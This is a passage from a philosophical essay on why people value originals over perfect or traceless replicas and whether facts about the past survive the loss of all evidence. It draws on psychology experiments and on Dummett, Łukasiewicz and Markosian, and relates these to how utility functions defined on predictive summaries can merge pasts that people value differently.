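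If both documents burn, a perfect condensation of what remains cannot include provenance, because storing it anywhere would add 0.811 bits to some answer without helping anyone reconstruct an observable. A rival account, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), has a similar restriction. It proves that a language model's internal representations are a linear mixture of information about the underlying concepts, but only if the text the model has processed almost completely determines those concepts.

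Condensation offers one way to keep provenance. Demski points out that the variables it organizes don't have to be observable, and prefers to think of them as questions that people want answered. If Alice and Bob both put "Is this vase an original?" on the list of questions, any valid arrangement must include the answer, even though no one could ever look it up. The theorem applies only if they start with the same list and the same probabilities, so they would first have to agree on what the question means.

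## Originals and perfect replicas

Whether a vase is an original depends on which object it is, not on what it is like. Philosophers call things qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, and numerically identical if they are one and the same thing. Two coins fresh from the mint may be qualitatively identical, but they are still two coins. If someone scratches one, its qualities change, but it remains the same coin. The collector who turns down an exact replica cares about numerical identity, because he wants the very vase the potter made.

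### Three grades of replica

How perfect a replica is depends on what it would take to expose it.

A *look-alike* is a replica that nobody can tell from the original by looking, though a laboratory might. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, gives the example of *The Disciples at Emmaus*, a painting that sold as a Vermeer in 1937. Its value collapsed when people learned that a forger, Van Meegeren, had painted it.

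A *physical replica* matches the original atom for atom, so no test of the object can show that it is a copy. Other evidence still might, such as a receipt from the copyist, a film of the workshop, or a porter's memory of which crate he carried.

A *traceless replica* leaves no evidence anywhere, whether in the object, in documents or in anyone's memory. For every observation E that anyone could make,

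P(E | the original is on the shelf) = P(E | the replica is on the shelf)

An observer who can look anywhere will be unable to tell an original from a replica only if the replica leaves no trace of having been made. Whether a vase is the original or a physical replica still affects what the observer is likely to read in the copyist's accounts.

The collector's own memory is also evidence. When he turns down the swap, he knows which vase is which, so the dealer is offering him a physical replica at best. If he accepted, he would remember the swap. The replica would become traceless only if he and everyone else forgot the swap and every other record of it disappeared.

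Suppose the original is on a shelf and a perfect replica is in the cupboard below. If someone swaps them and all evidence of the swap later vanishes, the room contains the same arrangement of matter as it would have without the swap, and the two situations differ only in their past.

Beauty cannot explain a preference for an original over a perfect replica, and it may not explain one even when the replica is only a look-alike. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* describes the philosopher Gregory Currie's view that a painting and its copy differ aesthetically only if people can perceive a difference between them. On that view, a look-alike has all the aesthetic value of the original. Anyone who still prefers the original must care about something other than its appearance, probably its history.

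### Experiments with copies

For *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy objects. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* explains that the machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and that an accomplice behind a screen slipped replicas into it. Some children had an attachment object to copy, such as the blanket they took to bed every night, and others had a favourite toy. The children with attachment objects were less willing to accept an identical replacement. A quarter of them would not let the machine copy the object at all, and most of the rest wanted the original back.

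In the second study, six-year-olds saw a metal goblet and its copy. Some heard that the goblet was special because it was silver, and others heard that it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children valued the silver goblet and its copy equally, but they often valued the Queen's goblet above its copy. So they were not simply suspicious of anything the machine produced.

The copies in both studies were look-alikes. Hood has also predicted, in remarks quoted by the University of Bristol, that people would still prefer a favourite object to a physical replica accurate "down to the atomic level", but researchers can't test this with a conjurer's cabinet.

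Studies of adults have mostly used imaginary copies. In *Art and authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Bloom ran five experiments using scenarios in which someone duplicates an original. In one that Jarrett describes, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the scene by coincidence, and they tended to value the paintings about equally. The other half read that one artist had copied the other's painting, and they valued the copy especially low and the first painting especially high. Newman and Bloom concluded that people value an original partly because it is the product of a creative act.

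In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more if the sculptor had worked on it with his own hands than if machinery had done the work. This made far less difference for the furniture. The effect on the bronze was stronger when there was only one.

The covered-bridge paintings were at most look-alikes, and the bronze experiment compared ways of making a sculpture rather than an original with its replica. Participants in all five experiments knew how each object was made, so no copy could pass for an original.

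Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith then asked whether an object can survive its destruction if someone remakes it. Their paper, *Are artworks more like people than artifacts?*, reports two studies. In the first, according to the Yale Daily News, 37 participants read about a man who casts an object in plastic, discovers that it is deteriorating and has to remake it from the same mould. Some read that the object was art and others that it was a tool. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* reports that participants were less likely to see the second object as a continuation of the first if it was art. They were more willing to do so when the artist had made the duplicate himself.

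In the second study, 303 adults read about a painting called *Dawn*. Fungus had damaged it, so the gallery hired another artist to duplicate it, and the original was then destroyed. Different participants read different accounts of the original:

- The artist had painted it himself, or an assistant had painted it on his instructions.
- The design was his own, or it came from another artist.
- He thought it one of his finest works, or he regarded it as a sell-out piece for a hotel lobby.

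Only the first of these had a strong effect. Participants were more likely to say that the duplicate was not *Dawn* if the artist had painted the original with his own hands. Both studies used look-alikes, although a second casting from the same mould comes closer to a physical replica. Unlike in the earlier experiments, participants judged whether an object was still the same one, not how much it was worth.

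The clearest test of physical replicas is in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, where Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a machine that makes exact copies of anything. Each person considered one object: a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They rated the original and the copy on how much it would sell for, how much they would like to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum. The table gives the average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

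| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

The original scored higher in every case, though the gap for the sweater in India could have been due to chance. Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 609 new participants, asking only about price. This time the sweater belonged to each participant's favourite living celebrity, in case the Indian participants had not cared about Kennedy. Both groups now valued the original sweater more than the copy, but the gap was again larger among Americans, as it was for the painting. The two groups still agreed about the bone and the rock.

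Price is an imperfect measure of what a person values, because someone who doesn't care about a sweater's history may know that other people will pay for it. Participants in the first experiment also rated how much they wanted to own the object, and those ratings followed the price estimates closely.

None of the experiments described here tested a case with no evidence of which object was the original. Experimenters who ask people to choose between an original and a copy normally tell them which is which, and this gives them that evidence. It might be better to describe a stranger whose vase someone swapped for a replica long ago, leaving no evidence, and ask people whether the stranger had lost anything.

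### How history could make a thing valuable

People's preference for originals does not show that they have good reason for it. The philosopher G. E. Moore used "intrinsic value" for the value a thing has because of its internal properties rather than its relations to other things. Two things that are exactly alike, such as a vase and its exact physical replica, therefore have the same intrinsic value.

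Final value is value a thing has for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Many philosophers have taken this to be the same as intrinsic value. If they are right, the replica has as much final value as the original. The collector could still prefer the original as a means to something, such as a higher resale price, but he would be mistaken to prefer it for its own sake.

In 1983 Christine Korsgaard argued that this view confuses two distinctions. One is between value that comes from the thing itself and value that comes from elsewhere. The other is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not accept a warmer plastic parka instead, so they do not want it only as a means to warmth. But nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold, so the mink coat's value depends on facts outside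 it.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accept Korsgaard's conclusion that final value need not be intrinsic, but reject one of her arguments for it, which relies on the claim that the source of a thing's value may lie in people's desires. They reply that the source of a thing's value may be different from the features it is valuable for. In chess, legality comes from human conventions, but whether a particular move is legal depends only on the move and the position. Similarly, a man's love for a vase might make it valuable even though he loves it only for its glaze. A physical replica has the same glaze, so the fact that the value comes from his love would give him no reason to prefer the original.

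Shelly Kagan's 1998 example of value that depends on a thing's history is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan, as quoted in Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, grants that the pen's useful moment is long past but suggests that "the world is richer for the existence of the pen" because of what Lincoln did with it. An identical pen from the same shop would not have this value.

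Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They say original works of art may also be valuable for their own sake, partly because of their causal relation to the artist.

One objection is that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a desire for connection may explain why people came to value the dress without being what they value it for. They compare the dress to a wilderness that no human has touched, which people may value even if they could never visit it. The comparison is useful for undetectable differences because the wilderness does nothing for the people who value it. But they acknowledge that they are describing what kind of value such things would have, and leave open whether people are right to value them this way.

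### Objects, states and sentiments

A critic can accept the examples but deny that the dress itself has the value. Perhaps the value belongs to a state of affairs, such as the fact that a dress worn by Diana exists. That she wore the dress is an internal feature of that state, so the state's value is intrinsic and the examples don't refute Moore's view.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this reverses the order of dependence, because the dress's existence is good only if the dress itself is worth having. They also doubt that the critic can say whether the valuable state is that the dress exists, that it continues to exist, or merely that nobody deliberately destroys it. A person can think the dress deserves protection without thinking that its existence makes the world better.

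This dispute makes little difference to whether a utility function can distinguish an original from a replica, because either way, having the original on the shelf is a different state from having the replica there. It matters more for how much a utility function can express. If some valuable things call for care or respect rather than for bringing about more good states, then assigning a number to each state may leave out part of what the collector thinks he owes the vase.

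Tucker objects that none of the famous examples can have final value, even by the standards of the philosophers who use them. Kagan says that the pen has final value because it was once useful. But being useful is valuable only because of the value of what the thing brings about, in this case the end of slavery, so the pen's value depends on the value of something else. Tucker argues that a thing with final value cannot get its value in this way. The same goes for the coat, whose value depends partly on its usefulness. The dress would not have the same value if Diana had been a villain, so its value depends on the value of her life.

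Tucker considers three definitions of final value: value that does not derive from other value, value that makes it fitting to care about a thing for its own sake, and value that contributes directly to the world. The examples lack final value under all three. One could object that a thing lacks final value only if it is valuable *solely* because of other things. Tucker answers that a knife would then have final value, since its usefulness depends partly on its own shape.

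The objection is strong against the first definition but weaker against the second. On Tucker's view, someone who cares about a thing because they care about something else does not care about it for its own sake. Ordinary usage seems looser. A widow may treasure her husband's watch because she loved him, without keeping it for his sake or as a means to anything. If that counts as caring about the watch for its own sake, the dress can have final value. Tucker also concedes that it is unclear how the argument would apply to the untouched wilderness.

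Tucker holds that the pen and the dress have sentimental value, which is roughly the capacity to arouse a person's feelings. It is a value for that person, not for the world as a whole, and it is neither instrumental nor final. A utility function can easily include this kind of value, because even if the collector's preference is sentimental, he still prefers one state to another.

It is harder to say whether the replica would have sentimental value too. If nobody knew about the exchange, the replica would arouse all the feelings that the original did. If sentimental value is only a capacity to arouse feelings, the owner has lost nothing. But Tucker also says that sentimental value arises from a relationship between a person and a thing. If that relationship includes their actual history together, the owner doesn't have it with the replica, whatever the owner feels.

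### The contagion argument

Psychologists use "contagion" for the belief that an object can take on a special quality or essence through physical contact. A sceptic can argue against collectors that people prefer originals because they believe something of the maker or owner has passed into them. According to the sceptic, nothing has, so the preference rests on a mistake, and a person who gave up the belief would have no reason to keep the preference.

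Some of the evidence fits this. The sculptor's hands raised the value of the bronze, and one participant in the *Dawn* study said that the duplicate was a copy and "has no soul". Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020), in *The Vanity of Small Differences*, found a similar pattern with real works of art. They questioned 286 visitors to an exhibition of tapestries by Grayson Perry, and later showed images of the same tapestries to 199 people online. In both groups, people who agreed more strongly that the tapestries contained Perry's essence also rated them higher as art, even though computer-controlled looms in Belgium had woven them. The result is only a correlation, because varying when people read about the weaving did little to change their beliefs. People who already liked the tapestries may have been more willing to agree with flattering statements about them.

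Other findings are hard to explain by contagion. In the covered-bridge experiment, people valued the copy less even though a painter had made each picture by hand. Participants in both countries also valued original dinosaur bones and moon rocks well above exact copies, though nobody treasures these objects because of who touched them. Gjersoe and colleagues also cite studies in which Indian participants were, if anything, more concerned about contagion than Americans. If contagion were the main reason for preferring a celebrity's sweater, the gap between original and copy should have been at least as large in India as in America. The gap was smaller in India, and they suggest that Americans place more value on individuals.

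Contagion may therefore explain some preferences for originals, but probably not all. The preferences it does explain are poor evidence that people value history for its own sake. Someone who believes in an essence thinks the original has a property *now* that the machine failed to copy, and so does not accept that the replica is perfect.

The sceptic's argument works only against people who would give up the preference if they gave up the belief. The collector may agree that nothing of the potter remains in the clay and still want the vase for the true reason that she made it. Liao and colleagues also cite the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who argues that it is not irrational to value contact with the real thing, even if the habit grew out of magical thinking. They add that their own results are not evidence for or against her view.

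### What a replica can never have

Originals might also matter because they are unique. Kagan and others have suggested that a thing's final value increases if there is nothing else like it. Bradford objects in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* that if there is always some reason to increase value, and uniqueness adds value, then there is some reason to destroy all but one of the roughly 650 surviving Stradivarius violins to make the last one unique. Bradford thinks there is no reason at all to do this.

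In *Irreplaceable Value*, Bradford (2024) proposes that what matters is a different kind of uniqueness. Bradford defines irreplaceable value as value that depends on properties no new object can acquire, such as having belonged to the late pianist Glenn Gould. Many objects may have such a property, but unlike redness, it can't appear again in something new.

A perfect replica removes only one of the two kinds of uniqueness. The original no longer looks different from everything else, but it is still the only one of the two that the potter made. If the potter has died, nobody can make another vase with that property. Bradford's own example is the patina on a nineteenth-century chair. If the dirt had built up in the twenty-first century instead of over two hundred years, the patina would be fake. A machine could copy the position of every particle, but the particles in the copy would not have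 spent those two centuries on the chair.

Bradford quotes a stricter standard from the philosopher Erich Hatala Matthes, that an object is irreplaceable only if no possible substitute would be valuable in the same way. Matthes starts from an eraser owned by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who said he would hate to lose it even if he could replace it with one of exactly the same shape and dinginess. By Matthes's standard, a silkscreen print by Andy Warhol is replaceable, because its owner could reasonably accept another almost identical Warhol. Bradford answers that a second print may make up for the loss to the owner's collection, but the world still has one fewer Warhol and can never gain another.

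The two standards give the same result for a physical replica. A replica of a Warhol is not a second Warhol, and if an object's value depends on who made it, the replica cannot be valuable in the same way. But neither standard proves that the maker matters. Bradford assumes that artworks and historical objects are valuable partly because of their histories, then explains what kind of value this is. Someone who sees no value in history could agree with all of Bradford's definitions and still accept the replica in place of the original.

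Irreplaceable value has limits. Bradford denies that anyone should live on thin gruel to save a mediocre painting just because nobody can replace it. The reason to protect an object grows stronger as fewer objects share the relevant property. Bradford illustrates this with the curve y = 100/x, on which the reason to protect each Stradivarius violin has strength 50 when two are left and 100 when only one is left.

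Replicas do not count towards x, because they lack the property. Suppose that a museum owns one original vase and three traceless replicas, so each of the four has a 25% chance of being the original. On Bradford's illustrative scale, the expected strength of the reason to protect each vase is 0.25 × 100 = 25. If the museum has room for only one and throws out three, it will probably throw out the original. This gives a curator who cares about provenance a reason to find more room. The remaining vase would look exactly like the discarded ones, so a curator who cares only about appearance has much less reason to do so.

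### After the last record is gone

If a vase has final value because the potter made it, burning the archive doesn't obviously take that value away. The fire destroys evidence about the vase's past but doesn't change who made it, assuming that facts about the past remain true when no trace of them is left. Bradford's definition supports the same conclusion, because a property can be impossible to recreate even if nobody can tell which object has it.

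However, if final value can depend on a thing's relations, it could depend on whether the vase can be traced to the potter, since that is also a relation. Korsgaard holds that a coat can be valuable for its own sake on the condition that it is useful. Similarly, someone could hold that an original is valuable for its own sake on the condition that people can discover that it is one. The examples of the pen and the dress don't settle whether this condition is necessary, because everyone knows whose they were.

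Separating two losses helps show which view a person holds. Suppose that on Monday a fire destroys every record that could distinguish a vase from its physical replica. On Tuesday a thief swaps the two, leaving no trace.

| What the owner values | Loss on Monday | Loss on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Having the vase the potter made | None | The original |
| Knowing that it is the vase the potter made | The knowledge | None |
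| Having an original that people can identify | The possibility of identifying it | None |
| Feeling close to the potter | None, if the feeling continues | None |

Only the owner in the first row values an undetectable distinction. The owner who wants knowledge cares about the vase's history, but after the fire nobody can know which vase is which, so the theft can't leave that owner knowing any less. Many real collectors probably value several of these things at once, so they would mind both the fire and the theft.

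The children and adults in the experiments knew which object was the original, so any of the four owners might have made the same choices. The results show that knowing an object's history affects how people value it, but not how many people would think anything was lost on Tuesday.

I cannot infer from a collector's refusal to swap that he belongs in the first row, either.

Someone who refuses to swap an original for a perfect replica may be refusing only because he would know he had the replica. A clearer test is to offer him the swap together with a pill that will make him forget it, and to destroy all other evidence of it. If he still refuses, he wants the original itself, or at least does not want to deceive himself about which one he has.

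### A replaced pet or friend

Suppose a kennel exchanges a family's dog for an exact duplicate, and the family never finds out. Young children doubt that such a duplicate could be complete. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) showed five- and six-year-olds a live hamster that a machine had apparently copied. The children thought the copy shared more of the original's physical properties than of its memories, and they expected even fewer memories to carry over if the original had a name. Like people who believe in contagion, these children did not think the copy was a perfect replica, so we can't tell from their answers what they would think of one.

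Suppose a duplicate replaces a close friend and has all her memories. Most people would find this much worse than the exchange of a vase, partly because a friend, unlike a vase, can be harmed. If she is dead or locked up somewhere, something terrible has happened to her whether or not anyone ever finds out, and that is true regardless of whether provenance matters.

To isolate the question of origin, suppose the friend is living equally well in another country and she too has forgotten the swap. The person who now comes to dinner is kind, amusing and loyal, and sincerely remembers a childhood she did not live. Simply as a person, she matters as much as the friend. Bradford suggests that the value all persons share comes from something they have in common, and a duplicate would have that too.

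Bradford also notes that people would refuse a duplicate of someone they love, or even an improved version. The loved person has personal irreplaceable value, which gives the people who love her special reasons that others do not have. If that value depends on a shared past, the duplicate lacks it because she did not take part in that past.

The Monday and Tuesday test also applies here. Someone who only wanted to know that the person at dinner was their old friend would lose that knowledge when the evidence disappeared, and would lose nothing more when a replica replaced the friend. Someone who wanted to spend the evening with the friend they grew up with would lose that when the friend was replaced, even though every later evening would seem the same.

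## Past facts that leave no trace

The owner lost the original vase on Tuesday only if there is still a fact about which vase the potter made. Most people would assume there is, but some philosophers hold that once all evidence about a past event has disappeared, there may be no fact about whether it happened.

The same question arises about events that matter more than the origin of a vase. In the winter of 1650, an orphan boy lived with a farmer on a remote island. One night the farmer may have beaten him for letting the fire go out. The boy told nobody, both died of fever before spring, and the farmhouse later fell into the sea. A parish register shows that the two lived together, but the entry would be the same whether or not the beating happened. Suppose that, as with the traceless replica, nothing anyone could observe from now on would be evidence either way.

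Whether physics ever allows every trace of an event to disappear is a separate question. If it does, a realist about the past holds that the farmer either beat the boy or did not, even though nobody will ever know which. An anti-realist replies that we have no right to assume that one or the other must be true.

### Dummett's argument from meaning

The philosopher Michael Dummett set out the case for anti-realism in his 1969 article "The Reality of the Past". *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, written for students, explains his reasoning. Applied to the farmer, it goes roughly as follows:

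1. To understand a statement is to have a practical ability, which people show in how they use it.
2. What people can show is how they respond to evidence. They agree when evidence supports the statement, disagree when evidence counts against it, and suspend judgement when they have none.
3. Nothing in this behaviour shows that they grasp what it would be for the statement to be true beyond all evidence. Its meaning, and therefore its truth, must depend on what would justify asserting it.
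4. Nothing would now justify asserting that the farmer beat the boy, or denying it.
5. We therefore have no right to assume that the statement is either true or false.

"The farmer did not beat the boy" also lacks support, so the conclusion does not show that the farmer is innocent. It also does not imply that statements about the past are really about documents. Dummett's model was intuitionist mathematics, in which a statement is true only if it has a proof and false only if it has a disproof. Intuitionists do not assume that every statement has a proof or a disproof, but they still take mathematical statements to be about mathematics.

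Dummett's article describes two kinds of anti-realist. The first is an anti-realist only about the past, and considers the possible histories that fit the surviving evidence. The farmer beat the boy in some of these histories and not in others. In each history he either did or did not, so "he beat him or he didn't" is certain, although neither half is certain on its own. The second is an anti-realist about everything, and finds it senseless to say that something happened and left no evidence. Evidence can disappear, but anyone who correctly says that it has must have evidence of that. For example, a man who remembers burning a confession still has his memory as evidence that there was one.

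### Łukasiewicz and the open past

In "On Determinism", a lecture he first gave in 1922, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz discussed past facts whose effects have all ended, so that even an omniscient mind could not infer them from what is happening now. He held that we can say only that such facts were possible, not that they took place. He found this consoling, because it meant that moments of suffering and guilt could eventually disappear from reality as well as from memory.

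This argument depends on the laws of nature rather than on what speakers can understand. In *The Open Past*, Markosian (1995) develops a version of it from a common argument about the future. Suppose a proposition is true at a time only if something in the world at that time makes it true. If the laws leave open where a particle will be in one second, nothing in the world now makes it true that the particle will be in a certain place, or that it won't.

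Most laws of physics are also reversible, so if they allow a sequence of states, they allow the same sequence backwards, with every motion reversed. If a state could lead to either of two later states, the reversed version of that state could have come from either of two earlier ones. Nothing in the present would then make it true that one occurred rather than the other. Markosian concludes that anyone who accepts this argument for an open future should also accept an open past.

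Markosian later defended the open past himself. As a presentist, he thinks only present things exist, so he needs something present to make statements about the past true. In *The Truth About the Past and the Future* (2012), he suggests that the current arrangement of the earth and the moon, together with the laws of nature, makes it true that the two were more than a mile apart five seconds ago. When the present facts and the laws don't settle a statement about the past, he counts it as false. So if they don't settle what the farmer did, "the farmer beat the boy" and "the farmer refrained from beating the boy" are both false.

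Markosian's test is much stricter than Dummett's. Dummett's anti-realist can accept a statement about the past on good evidence, even if the evidence falls short of proof. Markosian considers the possibility that quantum physics gives some tiny chance that every particle came into existence five minutes ago. By his test, it would then not be true that anyone existed before that. He accepts this result, though he suggests that people who dislike it could speak of degrees of truth and call the ordinary account of the past true to degree 0.99.

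Realists have an easier time if they are eternalists, who believe that past things exist just as much as present ones, but at earlier times. An eternalist can say that the beating itself makes it true that the farmer beat the boy. A presentist who wants to keep such truths must find something else that makes them true. Corkum's *Presentism, truthmakers and distributional properties* discusses Ross Cameron's suggestion that present things have properties describing how they are across time, such as being first a child and then an adult. Such a property would be a trace only if someone could use it as evidence. It would also have to belong to something that still exists, and neither the boy nor the farmer does.

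### The truth-value link

On the standard account of tenses, "It rained in Boston an hour ago" is true at noon if and only if "It is raining in Boston" was true at eleven. Philosophers call this connection a truth-value link. By the same link, if the farmer beat the boy on 9 January 1650, it is true at every later date that he did so, whether or not any evidence of it remains.

Realists can challenge the third step of Dummett's argument with an example from *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, in which Dummett is in his college room at some time in 1969. It follows that in 1970 it will be true that he was there the year before, but not that anyone will have evidence of it, because a bomb might fall on Oxford in December. Someone who can draw the first conclusion without drawing the second seems to understand how a statement about the past could be true without evidence.

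The truth-value link is a widely recognized problem for anti-realists. *Truth, Verification, and the Past* lists their apparent inability to explain it among the difficulties for their theories of meaning. *A Theory of Presentism* gives three conditions that a satisfactory presentist account of past truths would ideally meet, one of which is accommodating truth-value links.

Dummett's realist and anti-realist agree that if a statement is true, there is something in virtue of which it is true. The realist allows that something to be at any time, but the anti-realist requires it to be evidence available when someone makes the statement or later.

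A witness in the farmhouse could therefore say in 1650, "In 2026 it will be true that the farmer beat the boy." A historian in 2026 has no evidence of the beating and cannot say that it is true. The anti-realist denies that the two contradict each other, because they can appeal to different evidence and so use the same words to make different claims, as two teachers do when each says, "One of my students understands this article."

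This answer is consistent, but it gives up what made the link attractive. The witness and the historian seem to be talking about the same beating, and the realist can explain how what the witness saw could make the historian's statement true. On the anti-realist's account, the historian cannot say exactly what the witness said. Dummett thought this showed that anti-realists take time more seriously, because they think that what people can say changes over time.

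On Markosian's theory, a statement about the past or future is true at a moment only if it holds on every possible route of history through that moment. If it is raining today, every route through today includes today's rain, so it is true today that tomorrow it will have rained the day before. A realist would infer that "It rained yesterday" will be true tomorrow, but this does not follow on Markosian's theory. Tomorrow's state of the world might be one that could also have followed a dry day. In that case, "It rained yesterday" will be false tomorrow, because one of the routes through tomorrow has no rain on the day before.

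### Burning the last letter

Ordinary thinking about evidence also favours the realist. A neighbour might have learned of the beating by hearing the boy cry, but hearing it would not have made the farmer hit him. *Realism, Modality and Truths about the Past* (Pataut, 1998) discusses the realist claim that "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" could be true without any evidence for it. Pataut grants that nobody can verify a specific case like this. That is inevitable, because whatever showed that Caesar had crossed would itself be evidence. But people who know that he crossed can understand that the crossing did not depend on anyone writing it down.

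Suppose the boy had described the beating in a letter that survived until last year, when its owner read it and burned it. Now even the owner has forgotten what it said. If truth depends on evidence, there was a fact about the beating while the letter existed, but there may be none now, so the owner could have undone the cruelty by destroying the evidence of it.

Dummett disliked this consequence. In *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*, Moretti quotes his complaint that such events are "expunged, not merely from our knowledge, but from reality itself". Dummett recognized that an anti-realist would not put it this way. To say that the beating happened but is no longer a fact, one would need evidence that it happened, and then by the anti-realist's own standard it would still be a fact.

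The anti-realist therefore avoids contradiction, but the result is still hard to believe. What the boy felt in 1650 does not seem to depend on what someone did with a letter centuries later. Unless the argument about meaning is very secure, it seems more reasonable to doubt its third step than to accept this result.

### Dummett's later view

In *Truth and the Past*, Dummett (2003) tried to avoid making the past disappear. One reason he gave for revising his account of truth involves the bridges of Königsberg. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could cross all of them without crossing at least one twice. In Dummett's example, an observer at each bridge sees a walker cross it, leaves at once, and later reports the crossing but not the time. Together, the reports establish that the walker crossed every bridge, so he must have crossed at least one twice, although nobody saw him do so and it is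 too late to check.

If a statement were true only when we could now verify it directly, a valid argument could lead from a true premise to a conclusion that was not true. Dummett therefore counted a statement as true if someone has verified it, can verify it or could have verified it. For observable events, the test is whether an observer in the right place at the right time would have seen them happen.

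This seems to rescue the fact about the farmer, because anyone in the farmhouse that night would have seen what he did. But Dummett held that there must be some ground, which may be indirect, for saying what an absent observer would have seen. He did not assume that there is always a definite answer, which would mean assuming, as the realist does, that the world is definite whether or not anyone has evidence about it.

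Moretti argues that the past can vanish when the evidence for it is lost. In his example, someone comes home to find a dead parrot on the couch and feathers in the cat's claws. These are good grounds for saying that an observer would have seen the cat kill the parrot. Once the owner has cleaned up and everyone has forgotten, those grounds no longer exist. Moretti adds that the past would also seem to change if new evidence overturned an earlier conclusion, even though no evidence had disappeared.

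The farmer's case might help Dummett in a way the parrot's doesn't, because a beating has a victim. If the beating happened, the boy observed it, so Dummett could say that the boy verified the statement at the time. But whether the boy experienced a beating is also a question about the past, and no evidence of that remains either. Anyone who treats the boy's experience as a settled fact has already accepted realism about it.

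Moretti thinks anti-realists could solve the problem by defining truth in terms of what an omniscient being could justify. But Dummett's argument starts from what speakers with limited abilities can understand, so this solution would not suit him.

### Hoping that the past went well

Many preferences about the past concern facts that are useless for prediction. Someone whose friend died alone at sea may hope the friend did not suffer, even if nothing will ever show whether that is true. The hope can be right or wrong in the ordinary sense only if there is a fact about whether the friend suffered.

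Caring about whether a promise to the dead is kept only sometimes requires traceless facts about the past. Suppose a man promises his dying sister that he will burn her diaries without reading them. When he stands at the fire, whether he keeps the promise is a fact about the present, so he can want to keep it even if he thinks that traceless facts about the past are not real. A century later, his granddaughter finds a note that mentions the promise, but no evidence of what he did. Her hope that he kept it requires a fact about the past that left no trace.

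If the past consists only of possible histories, the granddaughter can still assign a value to each history and weight it by its probability. She would get the same average as a realist who used the same values and probabilities, but the realist thinks one of the histories actually happened. On Markosian's view, if present facts don't settle what her grandfather did, it is true neither that he broke his promise nor that he kept it. Whether her hope succeeds then depends on its wording, because a hope that he didn't break the promise would succeed, while a hope that he kept it would fail.

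The best-known example of a preference about the past comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A patient wakes up in a hospital needing a safe but very painful operation, for which he must be conscious. The hospital gives patients a drug afterwards that makes them forget the pain, so he does not know whether he has already had the operation. A nurse tells him that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit says that in the patient's place he would prefer to have had the ten-hour operation, because the pain would be over.

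This preference concerns the past, but the distinction it depends on is detectable. The nurse can check the records, and even if she couldn't, the patient will feel pain later today in only one of the two cases. Suppose an hour of future pain has a utility of −1 and an hour of past pain has a utility of −w. The ten-hour operation yesterday then has a utility of −10w, and the one-hour operation today has a utility of −1. The patient prefers the longer one whenever w is less than 0.1. Even if he doesn't care about past pain at all (w = 0), he has a reason to hope that the operation is over.

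The distinction becomes undetectable if the patient had either a ten-hour or a one-hour operation yesterday, everyone has forgotten which, and no other evidence remains. The utilities are then −10w for the ten-hour operation and −w for the one-hour operation. If w is zero, the patient loses nothing by treating the two cases as the same, but otherwise he is treating two pasts as equal even though he values them differently.

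People seem to care more about the past pain of those they love than about their own past pain. Parfit imagines hearing that his dying mother faces months of suffering, and then learning that she has already suffered and died. He thinks this correction would bring him little relief. For a preference like this one, w is far from zero.

| Preference | Does it require a fact that has left no trace? | Does the predictive quotient preserve it? |
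|---|---|---|
| That a dead friend did not suffer, when no evidence remains | Yes | No |
| That the friend's family believe she did not suffer | No | Yes, for an observer who could ask them |
| To keep a promise to the dead today | No | Yes, for the person who made it |
| That an ancestor kept such a promise, when no evidence remains | Yes | No |
| To have had ten hours of surgery yesterday instead of one hour today | No | Yes |
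| To have had one forgotten hour of surgery yesterday instead of ten | Yes | No |

### Two pasts in one class

Let B be the situation in which the farmer beat the boy and N the one in which he did not. Because no trace remains, B and N give the same forecasts whatever anyone does, so causal states, and predictive quotients in general, put them in the same class by definition. If someone gives B a utility of −100 and N a utility of 0, that class cannot be assigned both values. The same problem arose with the vase in the museum.

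Whether B and N merge depends only on the probabilities of future observations. If the realist is right, the summary omits a real fact that distinguishes B from N. If Łukasiewicz is right, neither past is a fact any longer, and the summary omits a difference between two mere possibilities. B and N merge in both cases, so we can't tell from the merger which of them is right about the past, the realist or Łukasiewicz.

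Merging also requires much less than losing a fact does on either anti-realist theory. A summary built for the father whose daughter broke off contact treats her being happy and her being unhappy as the same, although she knows which is true. Dummett also counts evidence available to other people, and Łukasiewicz holds that a fact remains a fact as long as it has any effects.

Assigning each class its average utility can even give someone a reason to destroy evidence. Suppose that the boy's letter still exists and that its owner has read it. The situation has a utility of −100, because the letter shows that the farmer beat the boy. The owner could burn it and take a drug to forget it, leaving no trace of the letter or of what he had done. Without the letter, the probability that the farmer beat the boy is, say, 0.3. The average utility for the merged class is then

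0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 0 = −30

The owner's score would rise by 70, although he would have done nothing for the boy. If his utility function were defined on the full history, his score would be −100 before and after the fire, so he would have no such reason to burn the letter.

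## Whether physics ever erases a fact completely

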